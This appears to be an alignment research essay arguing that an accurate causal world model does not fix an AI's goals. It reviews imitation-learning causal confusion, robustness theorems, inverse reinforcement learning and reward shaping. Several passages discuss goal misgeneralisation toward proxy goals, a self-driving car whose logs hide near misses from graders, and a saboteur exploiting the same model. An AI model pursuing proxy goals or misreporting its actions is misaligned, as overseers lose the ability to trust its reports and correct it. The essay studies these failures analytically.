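# Why a correct world model would not by itself make an AI's goals generalise as intended

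## World models, goals and the claim that the first does not settle the second

Developers cannot train an AI system on every case it will meet, so they rely on it to generalise, or apply what it learned in training to new cases. Systems often fail at this. A common explanation is that training rewards a system for using any pattern that predicts well in the training data, including patterns that have little to do with how the world works. This explanation suggests getting the system to learn what causes what. The reasoning is that a system with a true picture of its environment will keep behaving as intended when the environment changes.

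An accurate world model is compatible with many different goals, so it cannot by itself ensure that a system has the goal its designers intended. Correcting the world model still addresses a real fault, and there are good arguments for doing it. Distinguishing a few terms that people often use interchangeably helps explain why it is not enough.

### Policies, models and objectives

A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. For example, "stop at red, go at green" is part of a driver's policy. A *world model* is whatever in the system lets it predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. A driver uses hers when she expects the car to slide if she brakes hard on ice. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any set of estimates of the probabilities *P*(*s′*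 | *s*, *a*) that is accurate to within a stated error. Here *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the true probability that the environment moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a*.

A policy can work without an explicit model. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) uses a thermostat as an example. If someone connects a heating thermostat to a cooling unit, the room gets colder and colder, because the thermostat responds to each drop in temperature by turning on the cooling unit. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) makes a similar point about model-free reinforcement learning, in which trial-and-error training can produce adaptive behaviour without an explicit internal model.

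A *structural model*, or causal model, is a world model that also represents which variables cause which, so that it stays correct when someone changes something from outside (an *intervention*). Smoke is usually evidence of fire, but smoke from a smoke machine, in Levine's example, need not be. A model that holds only the correlation between smoke and fire would wrongly treat the machine's smoke as evidence of fire.

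The *objective*, or goal, is what the system's behaviour is directed at, whether a programmer wrote it in or the system acquired it in training. Two shoppers with the same map of a supermarket take different routes because one wants milk and the other wants bread. An *ontology* is the set of variables and categories a model uses to describe the world. A botanist classifies a tomato as a fruit and a cook classifies it as a vegetable, but both can predict how it will behave in a hot pan. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets, such as the first snow for someone who learned to drive in summer.

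An AI's world model and its objective can go wrong independently. Levine illustrates this with a delivery drone, which can carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Even with a friendly goal, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic if its map labels a highway as the delivery address. Richens and colleagues describe how policy, goal and world model are related. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring an agent's goal, derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own theorem derives the world model from a policy and a goal. Each procedure needs two of the three to derive the third, so a world model alone is not enough for any of them.

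### The hope behind the structural approach

The *structural approach* is the proposal to get correct generalisation by making the learner acquire the true structural model. Its appeal is that it would prevent the kind of failure that *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes. Suppose each input has two parts, and a distribution shift changes how only one of them relates to the right answer. A system that relies on that part can do very well in training and badly after the shift. The shift would not cause this failure in a system that relies on the stable part.

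*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) examines systems that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. It imagines two copies of a neural network learning to drive. Network A sees the windshield and the dashboard, while network B sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road B drives properly and A does not. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so in the recordings a lit light and a foot on the brake go together. A learns to brake only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a reason to brake.

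Besides the illustration of the car, de Haan and colleagues ran experiments with the same structure on five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a car that has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and three Atari games. They trained learners with and without the expert's previous action added to the input, for instance as a small number printed on the game screen, and kept the networks and demonstrations otherwise the same. Learners that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance, or never reached it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the other learners but played worse.

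Outside such planted cases, the paper relies on earlier work, particularly driving results by Wang and colleagues in a simulator built on the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but when driving it covered little more than half the other network's distance and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Both collision figures have a wide reported spread, but the difference is in the same direction as in the Pong result.

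Ordinary testing misses the fault because the expert chooses every action in the recordings, so whatever follows from past actions keeps its usual relation to the next one. When the learner acts, its own actions produce what it sees, and that relation breaks. De Haan and colleagues proposed training one network to hold a policy for every possible subset of inputs (2ⁿ subsets for *n* inputs), then finding which subset contains the true causes, either by letting the policies act and comparing their scores or by asking the expert about selected situations. On MountainCar and Hopper, letting the policies act identified the true causes after some tens of episodes. Asking the expert did not help on the Atari games.

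De Haan and colleagues acknowledged that they had validated their remedy only in simple synthetic settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) repeated the criticism a year later and addressed the narrower problem of learners that copy the previous action. The brake light has since become a stock example, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls it a classic. Research on the problem it illustrates continues, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where humans look to steer a learner away from misleading inputs.

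The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim of learning representations that reflect causal factors and suppress spurious correlations, so that policies stay stable under shifts. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) goes further, arguing that agents must recover the mechanisms behind their data to generalise robustly, though it acknowledges that learning the causal variables remains unsolved.

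The objective in the 2019 experiments was known. The search used the game score or the expert's answer to identify the right policy, and the causal knowledge then let the learner act well by that standard. The experiments are therefore good evidence that knowing the causal structure repairs *competence* when the goal is supplied separately. When the system must also learn the goal, the same confusion can affect the goal it learns. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports work by Tien and colleagues on three robot tasks, in which reward functions learned from human comparisons relied on the wrong features even with many comparisons.

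### Could an accurate model contain what people want?

A more ambitious version of the hope is that a learner that models the world well enough, including people, might also end up with a model of human preferences, since these are part of the world and show in what people do. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) build a research programme on this idea in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*. The best statistical argument for it comes from Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a post written as a warning.

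Steinhardt considers a model that predicts which drink a shopper buys, *y*, from known facts such as price and the shopper's age, *x*. Between the two sits the shopper's utility, *z*, meaning how much he values each drink. Nobody observes *z*. The model has adjustable parameters θ, and its prediction adds up over all the utilities the shopper might have:

*p*θ(*y* | *x*) = Σ*z* *p*θ(*y*, *z* | *x*).

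The procedure chooses the θ that best predicts the purchases, then uses the fitted model to infer *z*. A model is *well-specified* if some setting θ\* matches the true distribution. Steinhardt's positive result is that for a well-specified model, as the data grow without limit, the procedure gives the correct probabilities for *z*, even though the learner never observes it. If we replace the drinks with everything people do, and the utilities with human preferences, prediction alone would seem to be enough to learn human values.

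Levine explains the reason for language models, and it holds for predictors in general. A model can be scored by its average *surprise*, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This average equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two are the same. So if the true distribution is among the candidates, no other candidate predicts better.

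Steinhardt mentions "a number of technical conditions" and does not list them. The usual ones for this kind of fitting are these:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, or close enough, and their number grows without limit.
- The predictions vary smoothly with θ, and the best-fitting θ cannot drift off to infinity.
- The training procedure actually finds the best-fitting θ.
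- The parameters are *identifiable*, which means that no two settings of θ give the same distribution of observations.

The data constrain only the sum over *z*, so for hidden variables "well-specified" has to mean that the model class also contains the true relation between utility and purchase, and that no other relation in the class fits the purchases equally well. The second condition, identifiability, matters most. Suppose one shopper likes cola and buys it, while another prefers lemonade but reliably picks up cola by mistake. Their receipts are identical. If the model class allows for both explanations, the shopper's preference is *underdetermined*: both fit the evidence equally well, and more receipts of the same kind will not separate them.

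The requirement of unlimited data also matters. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on a theory of Bayesian inference which predicts that learning can sometimes favour a simpler, less accurate model over a complex, accurate one. So finite training may not select the true model, even when it is among the candidates.

The problem is worse when the model is *mis-specified*, meaning that the truth is not among its candidates. Steinhardt's example is a straight line fitted to points on a curve. The slope depends on which stretch of the curve the data came from, and a line that fits one stretch is badly wrong on another. This differs from overfitting, where a model with too little data fits noise, because more data from the same stretch does not help. In the drinks example, suppose people want cold drinks on warm days but the data do not include the temperature. The fitted model may attribute the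 choices to another variable that happens to track the weather. It may also become less certain about everyone's utilities, or move the utilities closer together so that chance can explain the variation. It will probably do some of each, and its conclusions about what people want will be systematically biased while its predictions still look good. Labelling *z* "the utility function" also does not make it one, because the shopper's preferences may not have that form.

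The statistics notebook *Misspecification in Statistical Models* takes it as obvious that very few real models are well-specified. A reply under Steinhardt's post objects that a capable AI would not be limited to straight lines, since it would notice the bad fit and try other families of model until one fitted. That is a fair answer to mis-specification, which is a kind of inaccuracy, but it does not solve the problem of the two shoppers. A larger family of models contains more explanations of the same receipts, so if anything it makes ties between explanations more likely.

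Steinhardt suggests requiring good predictions across a wide range of situations that could arise, as well as those that did. Any part of a utility function that would affect what someone does in at least one of those situations would then have to be right. He adds that it is unclear how to train for this, because nobody observes the situations that did not happen. Still, this requirement is very close to the aim of the structural approach. The best argument for that approach is that a good enough structural model of human beings would get their preferences right wherever those preferences affect what they do.

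### What would still be open

Suppose all of that succeeds, and a self-driving car has a flawless structural model of the road and everyone on it. The model represents the brake light as an effect of braking, and it can predict how passengers would react to any manoeuvre and what they would prefer. There are still three separate ways the car might not do what its designers wanted.

The car may have the wrong objective. Its model predicts what will follow if it brakes early or late, but does not rank the outcomes. Suppose the intended goal was to carry passengers safely, and a *proxy goal*, keeping passengers from complaining, earned exactly the same reward in training. Both goals can make use of the same perfect model. If the car acquired the proxy, it will drive just as skilfully but pursue the wrong goal in situations where the two goals require different actions. Researchers call this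 *goal misgeneralisation*, and they have produced it in small trained agents. Two kinds of finding would refute the claim that an accurate world model does not settle an AI's goals. One is a proof that, under some realistic kind of training, such a model rules out every goal except the intended one. The other is a series of experiments in which improving the world model, with the reward unchanged, reliably made proxy goals disappear.

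*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) offers a sceptical reply. One well-known misgeneralising agent collects keys and ignores the chests they open, and the paper points out that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. It adds that known examples of misgeneralisation fall far short of what arguments for catastrophe require, and that many of them depend on very simple systems. A model's ability to explain the mistake shows what it knows, but does not by itself show that it would pursue the intended goal. The weakness of the examples is relevant to how large the gap between knowing and pursuing is in practice, but only evidence from more capable systems can settle that.

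Even if the objective uses the right words, someone has to connect them to the right part of the model. The designers want passengers to be "safe", but the car's model may be built from positions, speeds and forces. It may have no single variable for safety, or several that matched throughout training but would differ in a crash. Finding what in a learned ontology corresponds to a human concept is the problem of *ontology identification*. Levine raises it when he asks *whose* variables a recovered world model is expressed in. The problem would be solved if accurate models of the same world had to use variables that translate into one another, and if there were a reliable way to translate between them. Levine cites Wentworth and Lorell, who prove a result of this kind under certain conditions, and calls it a first answer. It is still unknown whether concepts like safety meet those conditions.

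The last gap is between what the system's internal states represent and what it reports. The car's internal states might register that it passed within centimetres of a cyclist while its log describes an uneventful trip. If people grade the logs by what they can check, a false log that they believe scores as well as a true one. Information that a system's internal states carry but its outputs do not reveal is called *latent knowledge*, and eliciting it is a separate research problem. The claim that this gap exists would be refuted if someone showed that making the world model more accurate, with no further measure aimed at honesty, is enough to make reports match internal states in cases that the graders cannot check.

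Closing one of these gaps does not close the others. For example, a self-driving car that reports every near miss truthfully may still be trying to avoid complaints.

Da Costa and colleagues, who have great faith in world models, concede that the ability to model other minds does not guarantee benevolence, since a competitor can use it to manipulate or deceive. They suggest prescribing that the agent's actions comply with the preferences it has inferred. That may be a good suggestion, but the prescription is an addition to the model. Their framework, active inference, can make this hard to see because it treats an agent's preferences as part of its world model. Under that definition, a world model does settle the goal, but someone still has to get the right preferences into it. Levine's presentation of active inference avoids the ambiguity by listing the goal separately from the world model.

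An accurate world model may be necessary for an AI's goals to generalise as intended, but it is not *sufficient*. A system with a good goal can still fail if its world model is wrong, as the drone example shows, and it cannot aim at a human concept that its model cannot represent. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under stated assumptions, any agent which adapts well to a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This suggests that capable systems will have such models whether or not anyone sets out to build them in.

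## Theorems on what capable agents must learn about their environment

People often cite the *good regulator theorem*, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of that system. The theorem shows less than that because, as Richens and colleagues point out, a "model" in the theorem's sense can be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state. Since 2024 several papers have proved sharper versions, and in all of them the objective is separate from the model.

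### Adapting to many shifts requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt draw a decision task as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Most of its nodes are *chance variables*, which describe the environment. One node is the agent's decision, *D*, and the arrows into *D* show what the agent can observe when deciding. Another node is the utility, *U*, a number that depends only on the variables with arrows into it. In one of their examples, a doctor sorts patients by risk. Diseases, symptoms and medical history would be chance variables, the risk category would be the decision, and the utility would score that category against the patient's true condition.

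The environment can then change. A *local intervention* replaces the value of a variable with a function of that value alone, *v* → *f*(*v*). It can fix the variable at one value, as a drug does if it cures a disease in every patient. It can also shift the variable's value by a set amount, or swap true and false. A *mixture* applies one intervention with some probability and another otherwise, as when the drug works in only 70% of patients.

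The restriction to local interventions keeps the proof from assuming the causal knowledge it is meant to derive. Local interventions are possible in any causal graph, but interventions that make one variable depend on another may not be. If a disease causes a symptom, for example, making the disease also depend on the symptom would create a loop, so one has to know the graph to say which interventions of this kind are possible.

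An agent's regret after a shift is the difference between what the best policy would achieve and what the agent's own policy achieves:

δ = *E*[*U* | best policy] − *E*[*U* | agent's policy].

The agent is told which shift has happened but gets no practice in the new conditions. The doctor, for example, moves to a ward where the patients have taken a drug that cures some diseases and has side effects, and must sort these patients correctly from the first day. Being told about the shift only makes the task easier, so an agent that was not told would need at least as much knowledge.

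Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about this setting:

- **Theorem 1** concerns a perfect agent, one with zero regret for *U* after every mixture of local interventions. Its policies determine the causal graph, and all the probabilities in it, for every variable that affects *U* directly or through other variables.
- **Theorem 2** allows regret up to δ. The policies then determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ as long as δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from it.
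- **Theorem 3** is the converse. Anyone who has the true causal model can compute the best policy after any such shift "for any given U", and an approximate model yields policies with low regret.

These results hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require fine tuning. For example, a variable might change the spread of an outcome without changing its average at all. An agent that maximises the average has no reason to respond to that variable, so we can infer nothing about the variable from the agent's behaviour.

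An invented case shows how the proof of Theorem 1 gets probabilities out of choices. Every morning an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 1 more than leaving it at home if it rains, and 1 less if the day stays dry. An observer wants to find *p*, the probability of rain when someone forces the sky to be cloudy. With a forced cloudy sky the agent takes the umbrella, which shows only that *p* is above one half. So the observer tries mixtures: with probability *q* someone forces the sky to be cloudy, and otherwise someone forces the day to be dry. The advantage of carrying the umbrella is then

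*q*(2*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*).

The agent carries the umbrella when *q* is close to 1 and leaves it when *q* is close to 0. Suppose it switches at *q* = 5/7. At that point the advantage is zero, so 2*p* − 1 = 0.4 and *p* = 0.7. The observer repeats the procedure with a forced clear sky and gets a probability of rain of, say, 0.1. Changing the sky changed the probability of rain, so the observer can conclude from the agent's umbrella choices alone that clouds are a cause of rain.

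In the full proof, once the observer has found how the direct causes of *U* behave, it uses the agent's choices in the same way to find the causes of those causes, and so on. The online post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains intuitively that to keep *U* under control despite disturbances, an agent has to take account of everything that influences *U*, then everything that influences those influences. Richens and Everitt also tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, to see how its accuracy depended on the agent's regret.

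None of this shows that ordinary training will produce such an agent. A table of how often a disease and a symptom occur together fits "the disease causes the symptom" and "the symptom causes the disease" equally well, however many patients it covers. An agent that must cope with changes to either variable has to know which is right, but it cannot learn this from such a table without further assumptions. Training for robustness therefore implicitly requires causal discovery, and it fails if the data do not make that possible.

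### The objective is an input to the theorems

The observer in the umbrella case knew what the agent wanted. Suppose that carrying the umbrella in the rain is really worth 2 more to the agent than leaving it, because it hates getting wet. The same switch at *q* = 5/7 now gives 3*p* − 1 = 0.4, so *p* is about 0.47 and not 0.7. One pattern of behaviour fits two combinations of weather and utility. Richens and Everitt avoid this by assuming that *U* is known. (Attempts to infer rewards from behaviour run into a similar ambiguity.)

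This assumption matters for one of the uses they suggest. They hope that overseers could extract an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently robust controller, even one whose workings nobody understands. To do this, the overseers would need to use the objective the controller is actually pursuing. If the controller has acquired a proxy goal and the overseers use the intended one, they may extract a false picture of the environment, just as an observer who misjudged the agent's dislike of rain would get the probability of rain wrong.

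Low regret for one objective under many shifts implies a causal model, but the converse does not hold, because a causal model provides good policies for any objective someone specifies. With a perfect causal model of the ward, the doctor can find the best way to sort patients (Theorem 3), and a saboteur can find the worst way by replacing *U* with −*U*. The worst category differs from patient to patient, so a saboteur who reliably chose it on every new ward would, by Theorem 1, have to know the same causal model as the good doctor. Finding this model in a system therefore does not show whether the system is like the doctor or the saboteur.

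The theorems show that an agent with low regret for *U* after every shift must have a causal model. If *U* is the intended goal, a developer who could establish that low regret would already have the generalisation she wanted. The structural approach needs the converse, that a system with a causal model will have low regret for the intended goal, and the theorems do not provide this. Theorem 3 lets her get from the model to low regret only if she also gets the intended goal into the system. If the system pursues a proxy goal *U′*, the theorems apply to *U′*, and the system may adapt very well by that standard.

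The recovered model covers only the causes of *U*, which also matters when the goal is wrong. The self-driving car that tries to avoid complaints must have a good model of what causes them if it performs well on every kind of road. But the theorems do not guarantee that it represents a danger no passenger ever notices, so we would have to assume separately that it accurately models everything relevant to safety.

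Richens and Everitt also excluded tasks in which the agent's action changes the environment in a way that affects *U*. Their result therefore covered predicting a label or classifying a scan, but not most robotics. They expected this restriction to be unimportant. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) confirmed this in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, which proved that adaptable agents must learn the causal model even when their actions affect their surroundings. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous car, which occupies a lane and so changes the flow of traffic and what other drivers do. With this extension, the requirement to learn a causal model covers many more realistic agents, but the objective remains a separate part of the task.

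### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agents are *goal-conditioned*, which means they take a goal and the history so far as input and return an action. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities never change. A simple goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences and alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

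The *depth n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The *failure rate* δ, a relative measure in this paper, sets a floor on competence: for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Write *P* for the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The main theorem shows that the agent's policy determines an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

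√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. The agent must repeatedly return to state *s* and take action *a*. Its first move commits it to betting either that *s′* will follow at most *r* times in a fixed number of tries, or that it will follow more than *r* times. A competent agent picks the more likely bet, so as *r* increases, it switches bets near the median number of successes. If it switches when *r* is about 25 out of 50 tries, the transition probability *P* is about one half.

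For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Other values show what the formula rewards:

| True probability *P* | Depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

An agent must encode an accurate model even if it achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, provided it can do so for very long sequences of sub-goals. The bound is less informative about rare events. If an event has a probability of 1%, an error of 0.02 is twice the true value, so the bound allows for an agent whose policy ignores the event altogether. This gap matters for safety because many accidents are rare events. The bound is also a worst case, and for nearly perfect agents with deep goals the error shrinks faster, roughly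 as δ/√*n* plus 1/*n*.

The result depends on the agent planning ahead. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about *myopic* agents, which care only about the state that immediately follows their first action. They construct a myopic agent that behaves optimally whatever the transition probabilities are. Its policy therefore puts no limit on those probabilities, so nobody could extract a world model from it. Such an agent may need to know only which action is most likely to work, and not how likely it is to work.

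Richens and colleagues tested the idea in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to only a few states. The agents learned from records of random wandering, and longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the goal depth that agents could reach with an average failure rate of at most 4%. The recovery worked even though the agents did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since they failed completely at some goals at every depth. That is encouraging, though an environment with 20 states is tiny, and the researchers name more scalable algorithms as future work.

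The original proof covers only agents that act deterministically and see the whole state of the environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both conditions and requires competence at far fewer goals. For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two bets, one of which must come true, wins half the time whatever the probabilities are, so it meets a standard of δ = 0.5 without knowing anything. The probabilities recovered from randomising agents are also less tightly bounded. At depth 51, with *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0, Cifuentes's error bound for them is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

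In all these theorems the goal comes from outside. An observer gives the agent different goals and learns about the environment from how its behaviour changes. The theorems therefore infer a world model from a policy and its goals, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Both need variety, since identifying the environment requires behaviour under several goals, and identifying the goal requires behaviour in several environments. A maintenance robot that met the conditions of the theorem would be as good at wrecking the machine as at repairing it, provided that both goals were within its depth. The robot must have a world model because it can achieve such a wide range of goals, and for the same reason that model is neutral between wrecking and repairing.

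The 2024 theorem guarantees a stronger model than the 2025 theorem does. Suppose that two features of the environment, *X* and *Y*, change within the same time step, and that *X* causes *Y*. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of *X* and *Y* is after each action. It does not need to know which causes which, and generally cannot infer this from the transition probabilities. The direction of causation matters only when someone interferes with *X* or *Y* directly. So an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment must have a world model, but an agent that can adapt to changes in the environment must have a structural model, which contains strictly more information.

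Richens and colleagues prove that the policy "contains" a world model in the sense that it encodes enough information to reconstruct the environment. The proof does not establish whether the agent uses anything like a model when it plans, or what the agent can be said to know.

### What a correct structural model does fix

A structural model matters most when someone fixes a variable that used to vary on its own. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI that recommends one of two treatments. The probability of a good outcome depends on the treatment, the patient's blood pressure and hidden factors such as fitness. The paper assumes that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its internal model correctly predicts the effects of each treatment in the training environment. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a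 separate drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level.

Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models that agree on everything anyone could have observed in training. Call them A and B. Working through their equations gives these proportions of good outcomes:

| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, according to model A | 20% | 80% |
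| With the second drug, according to model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would recommend treatment 1 to the new patients, and an AI with model B would recommend treatment 0. Both would have recommended treatment 1 throughout training.

The example has five equally common types of patient. In training, two types have healthy blood pressure without the second drug, so the data show how they respond to each treatment in that condition. The other three types never do, so there are no data on how they will respond once the second drug gives them healthy blood pressure. Model A predicts that treatment 1 will help two of these three types and treatment 0 will help none. Model B predicts that treatment 0 will help all three and treatment 1 will help none.

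Bellot and colleagues then calculate how far such disagreements can go. Among all internal models that fit the training data, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 can be as low as −0.4, and the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 can be as low as −0.8. An observer could rule out a treatment only if the lowest possible advantage of the other one were above zero. Neither is above zero, so the AI might choose either treatment. The −0.4 comes from the data on patients with healthy blood pressure. As proportions of all patients, 0.4 have healthy blood pressure and do well on treatment 1, and 0.2 have it and do badly on treatment 0, which gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Model B is the worst case, since 40% minus 80% is −0.4.

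The advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, a range 1.2 wide, which is twice the proportion of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. If 95% of the training patients had already had healthy blood pressure, the range would be only 0.1 wide, and behaviour in training might well be enough to predict the AI's choice. The theorem behind the example gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision, and an observer can in principle check this condition from behavioural data.

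Knowing the true structure would remove the ambiguity, because it specifies how the three unobserved types respond. If the world works as model A describes, an AI that has learned model B will switch to treatment 0 and help 20% of the new patients when it could have helped 80%. An AI that has learned the true structure will make the right choice, and a doctor who knows that it has learned this structure can predict that choice. This is a strong argument for the structural approach. More training data of the same kind would not have helped, because both AIs already had perfect training scores.

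As in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the objective is not in question here: both AIs try to maximise the same outcome.

In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) examine how a planner can use a causal model when its environment changes. Their example is a delivery rover that learned its policy in a city with mild weather and must then work somewhere with different friction and visibility. An ordinary planner detects at most a drop in its performance. With a causal model, the rover can treat the change as an intervention on particular parts of the environment. If the change is known, the rover replaces the affected probabilities and plans as usual. Otherwise, it keeps a joint estimate of where it is and what has changed, which it updates with each observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the planning problem keeps the mathematical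 form that standard methods rely on.

The problem definition lists the reward function separately from the transition probabilities, and the updating procedure does not change the reward function. The rover can learn that the road has become slippery, but someone has to tell it where the parcels should go.

### When the planner has the wrong reward model

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes agents in which the world model is clearly separate from the objective. PlaNet, a learning agent from 2018, has one learned model that estimates the current state, a transition model that predicts how each action will change the state, and a reward model that predicts the reward for being in a state. To choose an action, it generates many sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, adds up the predicted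 rewards, and refines the sequences that look best. The transition model is its world model, and the reward model serves as its objective.

Ngo and colleagues use this design to separate goal misgeneralisation from *capability misgeneralisation*, in which the agent becomes incompetent in new situations. They argue that a better transition model should reduce incompetence but can worsen goal misgeneralisation if the reward model is systematically wrong, because the agent then plans more effectively towards the wrong goal. They do not report an experiment on this.

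In an invented example, a planner comes to a fork in a corridor. One branch leads to a coin, which its designers want it to collect, and the other to a bare wall. With a rough world model, the planner reaches its target 60% of the time, and with an accurate one, 95% of the time. Otherwise it ends up in the other branch. Researchers have studied a similar confusion between a coin and a wall in the platform game CoinRun.

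| Planner's target | Coins collected with the rough model | Coins collected with the accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | 60% | 95% |
| The wall | 40% | 5% |

The better model improves the planner's predictions whether its goal is the coin or the wall. It makes a planner that seeks the coin much better at collecting it. But a planner that seeks the wall used to collect the coin by accident 40% of the time, and the better model removes most of those accidents.

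The example exaggerates how much designers lose when an agent with the wrong goal becomes more skilful. It has only two branches, so every failure to reach the wall is a success for the designers. In most real environments, a clumsy agent with the wrong goal would rarely achieve the right one by mistake, so the designers would have few accidental successes to lose. Greater skill might still make things worse for them, since an agent that is competent at something harmful can do more damage than a clumsy one.

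Developers still have reason to improve world models. In this example, a more accurate model improves the chance of collecting the coin as long as the planner's target is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose developers are 90% sure that the target is the coin. They can then expect the planner to collect it 58% of the time with the rough model (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and 86% of the time with the accurate one. But the share of failures that come from a planner that targets the wall and reaches it rises from about one in seven with the rough model to about two in three with the accurate one. Further work on the world model would only make those planners more reliable at reaching the wall.

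## Proofs about recovering a goal from behaviour and reward

Trained systems usually get their goals from examples of behaviour by someone who already has the intended goal, or from a reward signal that arrives when things go well. Several theorems describe what this evidence leaves undecided about the goal, even for a learner that knows exactly how its environment works and has unlimited data. Supporters of the structural approach therefore cannot always secure the intended goal by adding more of this evidence to an accurate world model.

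### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning represents the goal it tries to infer as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. It usually assumes that the agent collects as much reward as it can.

An imaginary robot starts in a hall. It can go straight to its charging dock, which earns a reward of 2, or go to the kitchen, which earns nothing, and then carry a tray to the dock, which earns 8. The run ends at the dock. Each step of delay halves a reward's value (a *discount rate* γ of 0.5), so the detour is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. The robot takes it because going straight to the dock is worth only 2.

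An observer who knows the building but not the rewards sees the robot go through the kitchen every time. Call the unknown rewards *x* for going straight to the dock, *y* for entering the kitchen and *z* for carrying the tray to the dock. If the robot is doing the best it can, then

*y* + 0.5*z* ≥ *x*.

The observer will learn nothing more from further trips. The true rewards (2, 0, 8) satisfy the inequality, but so does (0, 0, 0), which rewards the robot equally wherever it goes.

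Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards attached to states. A policy π is optimal for a reward function *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

(*P*π − *P*a)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

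Here *P*π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and *P*a holds the corresponding probabilities for an agent that always takes action *a*. The product (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state. The formula therefore requires the policy's next step to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. If the reward is the same everywhere, all states are equally valuable and the left side is zero. Every policy then satisfies the formula, so no behaviour in any environment can rule out a constant reward.

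One could exclude constant rewards by decree, since an agent that wants nothing is rarely a useful hypothesis. That still leaves infinitely many others.

### Reward shaping

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Designers often add small rewards as hints to speed up learning, and in 1999 Ng and colleagues proved that hints of a certain form never change which policies are best. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, with Φ = 0 wherever a run ends. The new reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

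*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose the kitchen has a potential of 10 and the hall and dock have 0:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to dock | 2 | 2 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5 |
| Kitchen to dock | 8 | 8 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = −2 |
| Total for the direct route | 2 | 2 |
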